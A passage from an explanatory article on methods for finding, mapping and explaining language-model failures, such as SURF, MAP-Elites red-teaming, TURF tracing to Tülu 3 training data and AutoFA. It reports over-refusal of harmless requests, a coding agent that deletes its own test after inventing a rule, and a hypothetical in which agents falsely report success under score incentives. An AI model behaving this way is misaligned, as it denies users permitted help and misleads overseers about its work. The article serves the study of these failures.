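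An average score doesn't show how often a model fails, so for some categories Rahn and colleagues also wrote a yes-or-no description of the behaviour and had a judge model check new replies against it. In the Paris category, about 29% of replies presented migrants as a problem. The researchers then replaced one attribute at a time, for example changing Russian to Polish, Paris to Rome, or tourists to local residents. All 20 replacements lowered the rate. This category comes close to a full risk mode because it has a stated condition and outcome and a measured rate, but how often such inputs occur in real traffic is unknown.

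### Timelines in Chinese

The principle on AI supremacy forbids the assistant from threatening humanity or advocating rule by AI. For Llama-3.1-8B, the search returned a category of queries in Chinese that request detailed predictions of technological development as a timeline, mention advanced technologies, and cover hundreds or thousands of years into the future. One query in this category asked for a sequential list of developments such as interstellar travel and mind uploading. Llama's reply predicted that AI would become humanity's "primary ruler" in the 24th century. Its reply to another query predicted that the first AI capable of wiping out human civilisation would appear in 2340.

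None of these queries mentions AI taking over. Rahn and colleagues attribute the failure to an interaction between the topic, the Chinese language and the request for a sequential list. They suspect that the model learned the association from separately assembled training datasets.

Some invented failure rates show what an interaction would look like:

| Question about technological timelines | Ordinary prose | Sequential list |
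|---|---|---|
| In English | 2% | 4% |
| In Chinese | 5% | 30% |

Asking for a list doubles the failure rate in English, and switching to Chinese multiplies it by 2.5 when the answer is in prose. If the two effects multiplied, the rate for a Chinese list would be 10%, but it is 30%. A tester who varied only the language or only the format would see a modest effect and might stop searching. To show that the topic also matters, the tester would need the rates for all four combinations of language and format on another topic, such as the history of bridges.

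Rahn and colleagues did not publish such a table for this case, so the size of the interaction is unknown. It is also unclear whether the condition is minimal. The published category includes the long time horizon, which the shorter summary omits, and a model can much more plausibly include AI rulers in a forecast for the year 2340 than in one for next year.

Whether these replies count as failures is also debatable, because predicting that AI will rule is different from advocating it. A stricter judge might pass many of them. Users may still find the predictions alarming, but a developer should decide whether the failure is "advocates AI rule" or "presents AI rule as the expected future" before measuring how often it occurs.

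### SURF

Murray and colleagues built SURF, the program that found Haiku's false rebuttals, on the same idea but with a simpler search. SURF trains no models and only needs to send queries to the model under test. The tester supplies a rubric describing the failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. The attributes come from the queries in Tülu 3's training set, so they cover the kinds of queries developers train assistants on.

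In the first round, SURF draws up to five attributes at random for each prompt, and a language model writes a prompt that satisfies all of them. It makes about 360 prompts in this way. Claude Opus 4.5 scores the replies from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring prompts go into a replay buffer together with their attributes. From the second round on, SURF draws each attribute a with a probability proportional to its weight:

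w(a) = Σ s_j, summed over the prompts j in the buffer that have attribute a

where s_j is the prompt's score. Suppose the buffer holds three prompts.

| Score | Attributes |
|---|---|
| 90 | contains a sum, asks for confirmation, is one sentence long |
| 80 | contains a sum, asks for confirmation, mentions a museum |
| 50 | mentions a museum, is in Dutch |

The attributes "contains a sum" and "asks for confirmation" each have a weight of 170, "mentions a museum" has 130, "is one sentence long" has 90 and "is in Dutch" has 50. The weights total 610, so each draw has a 28% chance of picking "contains a sum" and an 8% chance of picking "is in Dutch". The new prompts can replace old ones in the buffer, and the weights change again. A run typically lasts up to 20 rounds. Murray and colleagues usually ran 15 in parallel because each run converges on different attributes.

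The searches targeted five kinds of failure: using code unnecessarily, analysing a problem while ignoring the user's distress, using mathematics where it doesn't belong, wrongly contradicting the user, and refusing a harmless request. Each search returned 75 prompts, and the table shows the percentage that led to a violation.

| Failure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
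|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Analysis | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Rebuttal | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusal | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

The 100% result for refusals is possible even if GPT-5.1 rarely refuses harmless requests. Fifteen runs of 20 rounds, with 360 prompts per round, produce 108,000 prompts. If a model wrongly refused one in a thousand, there would be 108 refusals, more than enough to fill all 75 places. The search also steers towards failures as it runs, so even a much rarer failure could reach 100%.

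Low figures are also hard to interpret. Murray and colleagues note that the 0% for mathematics in the three Claude models could mean either that the models never use mathematics inappropriately or that the search didn't find the right attributes. The difference in refusals between Opus 4.5 (1%) and Sonnet 4.5 (100%) is probably real, because the same procedure found almost no failures in one model and many in the other. A difference between 9% and 13% is too small to rank two models.

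### Common attributes that don't matter

The buffer keeps only the top-scoring prompts, so it can't show how often prompts that mention a museum fail. A developer who sees that most of the prompts in it mention a museum may therefore be wrong to conclude that museums trigger the failure.

SURF's search can also make an irrelevant attribute common. Suppose that only the sum and the request for confirmation matter in the example buffer. "Mentions a museum" got its weight because it happened to appear in a mediocre prompt and in one that failed for other reasons. In the next round, each draw has a 21% chance of picking it, so a prompt with five independent draws has about a 70% chance of including it. Whenever such a prompt also contains a sum and asks for confirmation, it scores well, and the museum attribute gains more weight. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a neutral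 gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one.

Summing the scores to get the weights adds to the problem, because an attribute in ten prompts that each score 40 has a weight of 400, while one in four prompts that each score 95 has a weight of 380. Murray and colleagues told the judge to prefer realistic queries, so an attribute may also become common because it makes a prompt sound natural, even if it has no influence on the reply.

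Query-Category Iteration partly corrects for hitchhiking because it writes queries from subsets of the attributes. If queries without the museum score just as well, they enter the pool, and the museum tends to disappear from the next description. But the instructions always require five attributes, so if only three matter, the language model has to add two that don't.

Testers can remove attributes to find which ones contribute little. In the Spring Festival category, Rahn and colleagues removed each of the five attributes in turn and measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 claimed to have a family and a life history. Removing "the query is concise and direct" made the least difference, so they dropped it and repeated the procedure with the remaining four. They next dropped the required length, then the Chinese language, then the colloquial style, which left only the festival itself. The rate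 fell as they dropped attributes, but conciseness contributed little even though it was part of the best category the search had found. Whether it belongs in a minimal conjunction depends on τ.

A developer can get a first indication without running new queries by also keeping the low-scoring prompts. SURF scores all 360 prompts in each round, so a few lines of code can compare the failure rates of prompts with and without the museum. The comparison is imperfect because attributes that the search favours tend to occur together, but it can rule out many attributes that accompany failures without causing them, before anyone tests them individually.

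### Keeping the worst case in every cell

These searches concentrate on whatever scores highest, so they can return many versions of one failure. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes an algorithm called MAP-Elites that avoids this. In the paper's robot design example, an ordinary search looks for the fastest robot, while MAP-Elites looks for the fastest of each height and weight. It divides the possible heights and weights into a grid, called an archive, and keeps the fastest robot it finds for each cell.

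To use the algorithm on a language model, a tester might build a grid with the language of the query on one axis and the requested format on the other. The score could be the percentage of requested items that the model leaves out of its answer. One step of the search then goes as follows:

1. The program picks a filled cell at random, say "English, table". The query there asks for a table of the planets and their moons, and has a score of 40.
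2. It changes the query at random, in this case by translating it into Portuguese.
3. It runs the new query, and the model leaves out 70% of the items.
4. It works out which cell the new query belongs to, here "Portuguese, table", and compares the scores. The query already in that cell scores 55, so the new one replaces it.

If the new query had scored 50, the program would have discarded it, even though it would still have beaten its English parent. The program would have kept the query at any score if the cell had been empty.

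Queries can move between cells in this way, so a good query in one cell can help fill another. Mouret and Clune note that the algorithm is unnecessary if one can step directly from cell to cell, because an exhaustive search would then be enough. This is partly possible with language models. A query generator can write a Portuguese query that asks for a table, so a tester with a grid of 50 cells could generate 100 queries for each. That would also give a failure rate for every cell, whereas the archive gives only the worst result in each. If a model fails on 2% of the queries in a cell, 50 attempts have a 64% chance of finding at least one failure, and the cell will look the same in the archive as one where the model always fails. The archive is more useful when the grid is large, or when the generator often produces queries outside the intended cell.

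### Maps of failure

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) used MAP-Elites to map how failures are distributed across a grid of queries. One axis was how indirectly a query makes its request, from a plain question to a metaphor, and the other was how much authority the user claims. Each axis had 25 levels, for a total of 625 cells. A language model placed each query on the two axes, and two judge models scored the reply from 0 to 1 for ten kinds of harm. The reply's overall score was the highest of the ten, and a score above 0.5 counted as a failure. Each search used 15,000 queries.

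| Model | Cells filled | Failing cells | Failing share of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% |

On Llama's map, failures form one large region that covers nearly everything the search reached. GPT-OSS-20B's failures are patchy, with failing and safe cells next to each other, so a small change in how a user phrases a request can change the result. GPT-5-Mini's map has no failing cells.

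Munshi and colleagues take this as evidence that failures form extended regions rather than isolated points. But the Llama result reveals little about which conditions produce failures. When nearly every cell fails, knowing how indirect a query is, or how much authority the user claims, hardly helps to predict whether the worst query in a cell will make the model fail. The search started from prompts about harmful subjects, so the condition that matters may be the subject, which neither axis measures. GPT-OSS-20B's map is more informative because a query's position makes a difference, but its irregular pattern suggests that the two axes leave out something important. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that two dimensions lose information.

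All three maps also show horizontal bands, where the score changes abruptly at particular levels of claimed authority. Munshi and colleagues suggest that the models have thresholds for recognising authority. The bands could also appear because the model placing queries on the axis gives certain numbers more often, as people do when rating things out of 100.

GPT-5-Mini's scores averaged 0.47 and never exceeded 0.50, which is exactly the threshold. Another search method reached the same ceiling on GPT-OSS-20B, which fails in many other cells. The ceiling may partly reflect the scoring formula, which gives equal weight to the judges' votes and their stated probabilities. GPT-5-Mini seems much safer than the other two models, but a different threshold could change its map completely.

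Five other models, tested with only 3,000 queries per run, shared 28 failing cells. Results for some of them varied widely between runs. Over three runs, Mistral Large 3 averaged 146 failing cells with a standard deviation of 77, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 95 with a standard deviation of less than 2. A map from a single run could easily be misleading for a model like Mistral's.

### Choosing between the searches

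Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues compared several strategies in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026). Their program extends *STELLAR* and describes each query by its content, its style and any disturbance, such as a missing word. One system they tested is a car assistant that recommends places to go. The search combines descriptions that worked well. For example, it can turn "restaurant, Italian, rated 4" and "bar, German, rated 5" into "restaurant, German, rated 4" and "bar, Italian, rated 5". It can also change a value at random. Rules remove impossible combinations, such as a type of cuisine for a car repair shop.

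In more than a million tests across 18 configurations, guided searches found substantially more failures than random or combinatorial searches in nearly every configuration. When Sorokin and colleagues also rewarded queries for being unlike the failures already found, the searches found fewer failures but covered more types of failure on all five systems. A developer who wants to know how many different things can go wrong should therefore not judge a search by its total number of failures. Combinatorial search's low count is also weaker evidence against it than it seems, because a covering array is meant to try each combination once, not to collect many examples of the same failure.

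The result also depends on what counts as different. Sorokin and colleagues measure the distance between the embeddings of two queries. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, object that such measures may reward prompts that differ only in wording. They instead use a grid with prompt style on one axis and harm category on the other. This makes the variety easier to interpret, but harm is a property of the reply, so each cell combines part of an input condition with part of an outcome. A tester who wants risk modes would have to separate the two.

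The table sets out the costs and the judges of the four main searches.

| Search | Queries to the tested model | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Rahn and colleagues | 102,400 per search | Model trained on GPT-4.1-Mini's comparisons |
| Murray and colleagues | Up to about 108,000 per model and failure type | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Munshi and colleagues | 15,000 per map | GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Sorokin and colleagues | Over a million in the whole study | Language models, with numerical checks for some systems |

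Besides running queries, Rahn and colleagues had to train two generators, plus a scoring model and a filter for each principle. That makes sense for a developer who will test many models, but not for someone with one question about one product. SURF avoids this training, and often converges in 5 to 15 rounds, or 27,000 to 81,000 queries. The archive search used the fewest queries, but spread them over 625 cells, an average of 24 per cell.

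Abstractive red-teaming probably generates the most realistic prompts, because its query generator learned from real users' queries. But a naturally worded query can still be rare. The violation score doesn't reward a category for being common, and Category-Level RL tends to add attributes until very few real queries would match. SURF relies on a language model to turn five attributes into a plausible prompt, and on the judge to mark down strange ones. The archive search of Munshi and colleagues generates the least realistic prompts, because some of its random changes add text designed to confuse the model. With any of these methods, finding a condition's support requires counting matching queries in real traffic.

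All four depend on AI judges, and a judge's mistakes matter more in a search. Suppose a model never fails, but the judge wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand. A search with 108,000 prompts would then collect 108 false alarms, and the developer would see a list of 75 apparent failures. The search would also learn to write prompts that lead the judge to make mistakes. Some applications allow a more reliable check. For example, the car assistant returns each recommendation as structured data, so a program can compare the restaurant's rating with the one the user asked for.

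Without such a check, it helps to see how much the results depend on the judge. *CART* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models take turns writing test prompts and judging the replies, in every combination, while the model under test is always Kimi. This gives 49 searches, and in each one the judge's feedback influences later prompts. Differences between the searches therefore partly reflect the prompts each pair happened to find, and a separate control isolates disagreements between judges by having all of them score the same stored prompts and replies.

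## From a condition to its cause

A search can find a condition under which a model often fails and still leave the cause unknown. For example, the rewordings of "Is 2+5=7?" showed which details lead to Haiku's false "No", but not why they do.

Before treating a condition as a clue to a cause, a developer should reword the query without changing its content to check that the failure persists, and remove a descriptor to check that the failure becomes less frequent. These checks change only the input, so they can show that a descriptor matters but not how the model came to respond to it. To learn that, the developer has to change the suspected cause, such as a set of training examples, and see whether the failure rate changes.

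### Rewording the prompts

Murray and colleagues reworded prompts to check whether the failures SURF had found were one-off accidents. They took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, generated 20 versions of each that kept the substance, and sampled 100 replies to every version, for a total of 90,000 replies per search. The average failure rate was in the tens of percent for most of the searches, but low for the search for misplaced mathematics. Rewording the prompts reduced the rate only slightly.

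The repeated sampling corrects for luck in the search. A prompt that fails 5% of the time can get onto the list because of a single bad reply, but 100 new replies would show its low failure rate. High failure rates on new replies mean that SURF mostly found prompts that fail repeatedly.

However, an average over rewordings can hide large differences between them, like those between the versions of Haiku's sum. If half of the 20 versions always failed and the other half never did, the average would be 50%, and the failure would look robust even though its real condition was a detail of the wording. A developer therefore also needs to see the rate for each version.

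Rewording also can't show which descriptors matter, because it leaves all of them in place. If a prompt mentions a museum, its 20 reworded versions will too. To test whether the museum matters, someone has to remove it, as Rahn and colleagues did with the attributes of their Spring Festival category.

### From a reply back to the training data

Developers turn a language model into an assistant through post-training, usually on many datasets that are each meant to teach one kind of behaviour. A dataset can also teach things its curators did not intend. If the questions in a coding dataset happen to use formal language, the model may learn to respond to formal language with code. Murray and colleagues call this "chunky post-training", because the unintended lesson comes from a distinct chunk of the data.

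They studied it in Tülu 3 because Ai2 has released all of that model's training data. They focused on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate about 940,000 example replies. Their program TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) looks for the examples behind a given failure.

To prepare for TURF, a language model lists ten attributes of every training query and ten of every reply, and another model turns each attribute into an embedding. A clustering program then sorts the query attributes into 25,000 groups, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" end up in the same group. Embedding whole queries had worked less well, because it was hard to separate what a query was about from how it was written.

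Suppose a user asks for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting algorithm, in ten words or less and without code, and the model replies at length with code. TURF then takes four steps:

1. It identifies the crux, the attribute of the reply most responsible for the failure. Here that might be "provides extensive code examples".
2. It retrieves the 1,000 attributes of training replies that are most similar to the crux.
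3. It looks up the queries that led to those replies and counts how often each group of query attributes occurs. "Mentions a programming concept" had 847 hits, "mentions Python" had 312 and "is in Korean" had 3.
4. It matches the attributes of the failing query to these groups, and reports the one with the most hits as the trigger.

The trigger here is the mention of a programming concept. Python can't be the trigger, because the user didn't mention it.

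SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal vocabulary. TURF later traced this to the attribute "employs highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with 831 hits out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, with 85% of these uses in a single coding dataset.

Tülu 3 also sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' language models, including Claude. TURF's trigger, a query that asks who created an AI model, had only 212 hits. The count could hardly have been higher, since just 220 of the 940,000 training prompts teach the model about its identity. Ignorance is unlikely to explain the false claims about Claude, because Anthropic announced Claude in March 2023 and Tülu 3's base model has training data up to December 2023.

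The smaller count is arguably the stronger evidence. A hit count measures how many of the similar replies have queries with the attribute, so it will be high for any attribute that is common throughout the training data. "The query is in English" might get 900 hits for almost any crux. A log that contains only failures has the same problem. The identity prompts make up about 0.02% of the data but 21% of the hits, so they are roughly 900 times as common among the retrieved examples as they are overall. The hit count alone doesn't allow this comparison for formal vocabulary, although the figures for "elucidate" suggest that the link is real. TURF ranks triggers by raw count, but lift, which divides each count by the attribute's share of all training queries, would be a better guide.

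Some failures can be traced to their cause without such a tool. Tülu 3 refuses a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a keyword search of its training data found several examples in which the assistant declines to give the phone's technical details. The curators presumably wanted the model to protect confidential information, but it learned to refuse questions about the iPhone 13.

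### Adding the suspected trigger to ordinary questions

TURF's output is a correlation within the training data. One way to test whether it is causal is to add the trigger to questions that lack it, without changing their meaning, and compare the replies, using each original question as the control for its modified version.

Murray and colleagues did this with LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets supplies 6.8% of the fine-tuning examples. LaTeX appears in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% for the other mathematics datasets, and 65% of its replies use SymPy, a Python library that manipulates equations. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these replies it may invent the code's output.

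The researchers added LaTeX markup to questions from another mathematics dataset, for example changing "1,000,000" to "$1,000,000$", which leaves the number the same. The model's use of SymPy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented outputs were often wrong. The effect persisted through a later stage of training that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, although this stage might have been expected to eliminate a habit that produces wrong answers.

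A second experiment used a style from Tülu 3's data extraction examples, which contain phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:" and ask for a one-word reply such as "YES" or "No". The researchers applied the style to 1,500 logical reasoning questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench, without asking for a short answer. Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its performance dropped by 14%.

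The new style might simply have made the questions harder to understand. To check this, the researchers gave both versions to Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer. Its accuracy and reply length hardly changed, so the drop probably comes from something specific to Tülu 3. This suggests that Tülu 3's training data is responsible, but it doesn't show that the extraction examples are, since the two models differ in many other ways.

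### Retraining on different examples

The most direct test is to change the training data, which Murray and colleagues did for the false denial about Benjamin Franklin and the lightning rod. The roughly 250 suspected examples belong to CoCoNot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach a model to push back when a user's premise is wrong. In one of them, the user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the assistant replies that he didn't.

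In these 250 examples, the answer to "When did X invent Y?" is always a denial that X invented Y. A model could learn from them to check whether X really invented Y, as the curators intended, or to deny the claim in any question worded this way. Both rules fit the examples equally well, and the second requires no knowledge of who invented what.

The researchers trained a series of models, varying how many training examples reject a false invention and how many correctly answer a question about a true one. They measured how often each model denied true inventions. Removing examples of false inventions reduced these denials, and so did adding examples of true ones.

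This result is hard to reconcile with two other explanations. If Tülu 3 denied that Franklin invented the lightning rod because it knew too little about him, or because it had picked up the habit from ordinary text during pretraining, the number of post-training examples like the one about Watt shouldn't matter.

It also makes sense that adding true examples works. With 250 false inventions and no true ones, the wording predicts a denial every time. Adding 250 true ones reduces that to half the time, so a model that relies on the wording will often be wrong and will do better by using what it has learned about the inventor.

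A repair like this could have made the models more agreeable in general, so that they accepted Watt's airplane as well as Franklin's lightning rod. But the models rejected more than 90% of false inventions in every case, so they still made the distinction the curators wanted to teach.

In a second experiment, the researchers again varied the number of false inventions, but trained one set of models with the CoCoNot dataset and another without it. Leaving out CoCoNot lowered the background rate at which models denied true inventions. The denials therefore have at least two sources, the invention examples and a broader tendency to contradict users. Murray and colleagues see this as a sign that the datasets interact, but the background rate would also fall if the two effects were separate and added up. To show an interaction, one would have to find that each additional invention example has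 a larger effect when CoCoNot is present.

The researchers ran a similar test on a harmless quirk of Tülu 3, which tends to end its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples show this pattern, and the phrase appears in 93% of the replies to prompts that number their parts "1." and "2.". When the researchers deleted the phrase from all the training replies, the trained model never used it, so the habit can't come from earlier training. When they trained the model on mixtures of replies with and without the phrase, how often it used the phrase depended on the proportions.

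### How far the retraining results reach

Some of the attributions have stronger support than others. For the inventions and the closing phrase, Murray and colleagues changed the training data and saw the behaviour change. For LaTeX and the extraction style, they changed only the input. The link between formal vocabulary and code is plausible but rests mainly on counts, and nobody has retrained Tülu 3 with the coding questions rewritten in plain language.

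The retraining experiments also left out most of what follows supervised fine-tuning. Tülu 3 goes through two further stages, one that trains it on pairs of better and worse replies and one that rewards answers a program can check. The researchers measured three unintended habits after each stage. The habits grew stronger or weaker with no clear pattern, but in general they did not disappear. They also appeared in Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, most consistently in the smallest. A developer can therefore expect a bad chunk of fine-tuning data to affect the finished model, but can't predict how strongly.

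All of these experiments used single prompts with no earlier conversation, and the false denials seem to depend partly on that. When the researchers put other exchanges before the questions about inventions, every kind reduced the false denials, even random exchanges on unrelated topics. Exchanges in which the assistant rejected a false invention reduced them least, but still left far fewer than with no earlier conversation. The condition may therefore need to specify that the question is the first message in the conversation. The training examples are also single questions, so the habit may depend on the input resembling them in this way.

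TURF's biggest restriction is that it needs the training data, which the developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini don't publish. Outsiders can show that Haiku rejects "Is 2+5=7?" and find out which details of the wording matter, but only Anthropic can look for the training examples responsible and retrain the model without them.

### Calculating influence instead of retraining

Retraining a large model to test every suspected cause takes a lot of compute. Influence functions estimate what would happen if a single training example were removed and the model retrained. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) uses them to group errors that are "wrong for the same reason". In its example, a developer has moved a model that detects hip fractures to a new hospital. The model might fail on some X-rays because it relies on a signal from the first hospital's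 scanner, and on others because they show a kind of patient absent from its training data. The two groups of errors need different remedies.

The influence of a training example z′ on a test example z is

I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L lists how the model's error on an example would change with each of its parameters, and H describes how the total error curves around the trained model. Each test example has a list of influences, one for every training example. Wang and colleagues compress these lists into short embeddings and cluster them. Their method, InfEmbed, outperformed earlier ones on two benchmarks. It can also list the training examples that did most to cause the errors in each cluster, which gives a developer a place to start investigating.

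The weakness of this approach is that it considers removing one example at a time. When 250 examples teach the same lesson, removing one may change very little because the other 249 remain. TURF handles such cases more easily, as it counts whole groups of similar examples.

The groups may also be less causal than the name suggests. In a simplified case that considers only the network's last layer, Wang and colleagues show that two examples count as similar when the network represents them similarly and makes similar errors on them. This is close to Domino's method of grouping examples by content and mistake. An influence score is best used to decide which training examples to remove first in a real retraining experiment.

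### Adding and removing failure modes

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) works from the input and needs no training data. It defines a failure mode as a minimal structural condition that a tester can manipulate and that makes a wrong answer more likely, which is close to the definition of a risk mode. A language model compares wrong solutions with reference solutions and drafts a list of candidate failure modes. The method then adds these to problems the tested model had solved and removes them from problems it got wrong.

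To rank the failure modes, Yang calculates their Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint result fairly among its contributors that comes from game theory. Imagine adding the failure modes to a problem one at a time, in every possible order. The Shapley value of a failure mode is the average change in the result at the moment of its addition:

φᵢ = Σ over S of |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

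K is the number of failure modes, S is any set of them that leaves out i, and v(S) is the result when the modes in S are present. The calculation covers all 2ᴷ combinations, so Yang limits K to five, which keeps the total to 32. "Area calculation" had the highest value (0.37) in a group of simple geometry and arithmetic problems, and "overlooking constraints" had the highest (0.25) in a group of logic problems.

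Adding and removing conditions gives much better evidence than reading through wrong answers, but the Shapley value can be zero for a descriptor that affects whether the model fails. In the earlier example, a model fails on Portuguese queries that ask for a table, and on queries in other languages that quote a long document. Adding Portuguese causes a failure when only the table request is already present, and prevents one when only the long document is. Each happens in one of the six orders in which the three descriptors can be added, and in the other four Portuguese makes no difference. Its Shapley value is therefore zero, while the table and the document each have a value of one half. A developer would do better to look at the results for all the combinations, which the method has to measure anyway.

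Some of Yang's failure modes, such as "overlooking constraints", also describe what the model does wrong rather than an input condition. Adding this one to a problem presumably requires rewriting the problem so that its constraints are easier to overlook, which may change other things, such as the problem's length.

The rankings are also too unstable for deciding which failure mode to fix first. Yang repeated the analysis on samples of 5 to 40 problems. Different runs usually agreed on about four of the five failure modes but often ranked them differently. Even with 40 problems, the average rank correlations were between 0.33 and 0.44, meaning that two rankings agreed on the order of roughly 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

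### When the test is at fault

A recorded failure may come from a wrong reference answer or a grader that rejects a good reply, rather than from the model. AutoFA, an open-source toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA, checks for these defects as well as for model failures. The figures here are second-hand, taken from Barlark's *AutoFA Asks Why Models Fail. Several Answers Involve Studying for the Test* (2026), an article on an AI-written site that carries a warning about occasional mistakes.

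By that account, NVIDIA first sorted failures using a fixed list of categories from Scale AI. On BabyVision, a visual benchmark, one category, "observation failure", covered 89% of the failures. It means that the model misread the picture, which gives a developer little idea of what to change. NVIDIA then had a coding agent read the records, propose recurring failure mechanisms and write a small program to detect each one, which added 13 categories. With the finer list, wrong reference answers accounted for 11% of the failures on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. Across four visual benchmarks, defects in the task or the grader accounted for 8% of the failures.

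An 11% share of wrong reference answers can distort the search for conditions if the errors are concentrated in one kind of input. Suppose the person who wrote the reference answers kept misreading charts with a logarithmic scale. "Has a logarithmic scale" would show up as a condition with a high failure rate, even if the model read those charts perfectly. The condition would pass the rewording test, because the reworded question would still have the wrong reference answer. It would also pass the removal test, because the failures would stop once the chart had an ordinary scale. Retraining the model on the reference answers would even appear to fix the problem, by teaching the model to make the same mistake. The only remedy is to check the reference answers.

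Models can share a mistake, so a reference is not necessarily wrong when several of them agree on a different answer. In one coding task that Barlark describes, an agent had to let users of a scripting language change a single character of a string. The language already allowed negative positions for reading a character, with −1 meaning the last one. The model GLM-5.3 decided that negative positions were forbidden for writing, although nobody had stated such a rule. It deleted its own test of this case and then failed a hidden test of it. Another model, Kimi K3, invented the same rule.

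Another program, AutoTriage, uses a language model that can run code and tests to determine whether a failure came from the agent or from a defect in the task. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports that human annotators agreed almost perfectly on this distinction for a software engineering benchmark, with a kappa of 0.929. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.) The best of nine configurations, which used GPT-5.2 Codex, reached 0.833. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's failures to the task. A developer who relied on one of them would throw out valid tests and overestimate the agent.

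The format of a test can also be a cause. Suppose a benchmark presented its questions in the extraction style that led Tülu 3 to skip its working. The low score would result from both the model's training and the benchmark's format. Whether to fix the model or the benchmark depends on how people will use the model. If they paste in material under headings like "Context:", the failure will affect them too. If only the benchmark uses this format, its score underestimates how well the model reasons for users.

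### Explanations written by language models

TURF, TRUE and AutoFA all rely on language models to describe what went wrong. One objection is that these models can write a plausible explanation for anything, so a convincing explanation of a failure isn't evidence of its cause.

The usual checks on such explanations don't answer this. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to classify 32 coding agent failures, and the model's label matched the human label in 26 cases. That is good agreement, but a person and a model who read the same record can both accept the same plausible but wrong explanation. Barlark reports that AutoFA's claims matched the actual behaviour in 78% to 90% of the cases reviewers examined. This shows that AutoFA's descriptions of what the model did are mostly accurate, but not that it correctly explains why the model did it.

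The tested model's own account of its reasoning isn't a safe guide either. Yang took step-by-step solutions by GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, and passed the steps to a separate program that couldn't see the original problem. If the steps contained the solution, the program should have reached the same answer. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the program failed to reproduce 4.2% of the model's correct answers when the model had simply reasoned step by step, but 54.3% when it had first drawn up a plan. Some of these failures may only mean that the steps were too brief to follow.

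The explanation of one CharXiv failure depends on this kind of evidence. A question asks which line on a chart stays above the others, but the lines cross. In all three attempts, the model noted this in its reasoning, added that benchmark questions usually expect a line, and answered "yellow". The remark suggests that the model named a line because it thought a benchmark expected one. But it might name a line whenever a question presupposes one, and mention benchmarks only because this question resembles a benchmark question. A tester could distinguish these explanations by putting the same question in an email from a colleague who is preparing a report. If the model still answers "yellow", its remark about benchmarks probably doesn't explain the failure.

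The objection is therefore right about untested explanations, but they can still be useful. The account of Franklin and the lightning rod could have been just another plausible story, but it led to the prediction that examples of true inventions would make the denials rarer, and they did. A language model can suggest such explanations much faster than a person can, and the test is the same whoever suggested them.

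### Varying an agent's circumstances

Cause and coincidence are especially hard to separate in agents, because a single run can involve dozens of steps. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) looks for recurring patterns in the runs of coding agents, such as repeating the same kind of search. These search loops are common and correlate with failure. But many of the patterns become more frequent as tasks get harder, and agents fail harder tasks more often anyway, so an agent may repeat searches because it is already stuck. The paper therefore calls its comparisons descriptive rather than causal. Counterintuitively, agents skipped a formal final check more often in successful runs than in failed ones.

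Experimenters can get around the problem of difficulty by giving the same tasks to agents that differ in known ways. *Pairing Matters* (2026) compares coding agents by model, harness and each pairing of the two, and sorts 1,100 failed runs into five types. Both the number of failures and the mix of types differ between models. This design can show whether a failure comes from the model, the harness or only a particular pairing. But harnesses differ in many ways at once, so the result doesn't show which part of a harness matters.

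Experiments that vary an agent's instructions, tools and incentives one by one, and in every combination, are hard to find. The design itself is simple. Suppose a developer worries that a coding agent reports success when its program doesn't work. The developer varies whether the instructions tell the agent to report problems or to finish no matter what, whether it can run tests, and whether the prompt mentions a score for completed tasks. That gives eight combinations, and the agent attempts the same 200 tasks under each. The rates of false reports might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

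| Instructions | Score mentioned | Can run tests | Can't run tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report problems | No | 1% | 2% |
| Report problems | Yes | 2% | 4% |
| Finish no matter what | No | 2% | 5% |
| Finish no matter what | Yes | 3% | 24% |

Any single change to the safest combination raises the rate from 1% to 2%. With 200 tasks per combination, that is the difference between two false reports and four, which could easily be luck. A developer who tried the changes one at a time would probably conclude that none of them matters. With all three changes the rate is 24%, and reversing any one lowers it to 5% or less. The conjunction of all three is therefore minimal for a threshold of 10%.

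The tasks are the same in every combination, so their difficulty can't account for the difference. The developer can also use the table to choose a repair. Letting the agent run tests reduces the rate to 3%, dropping the mention of a score reduces it to 5%, and neither requires access to the model's training data. The table doesn't explain why the model responds to this combination as it does. To find that out, someone would again have to look at how its developers trained it.

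## When two failures count as the same mode

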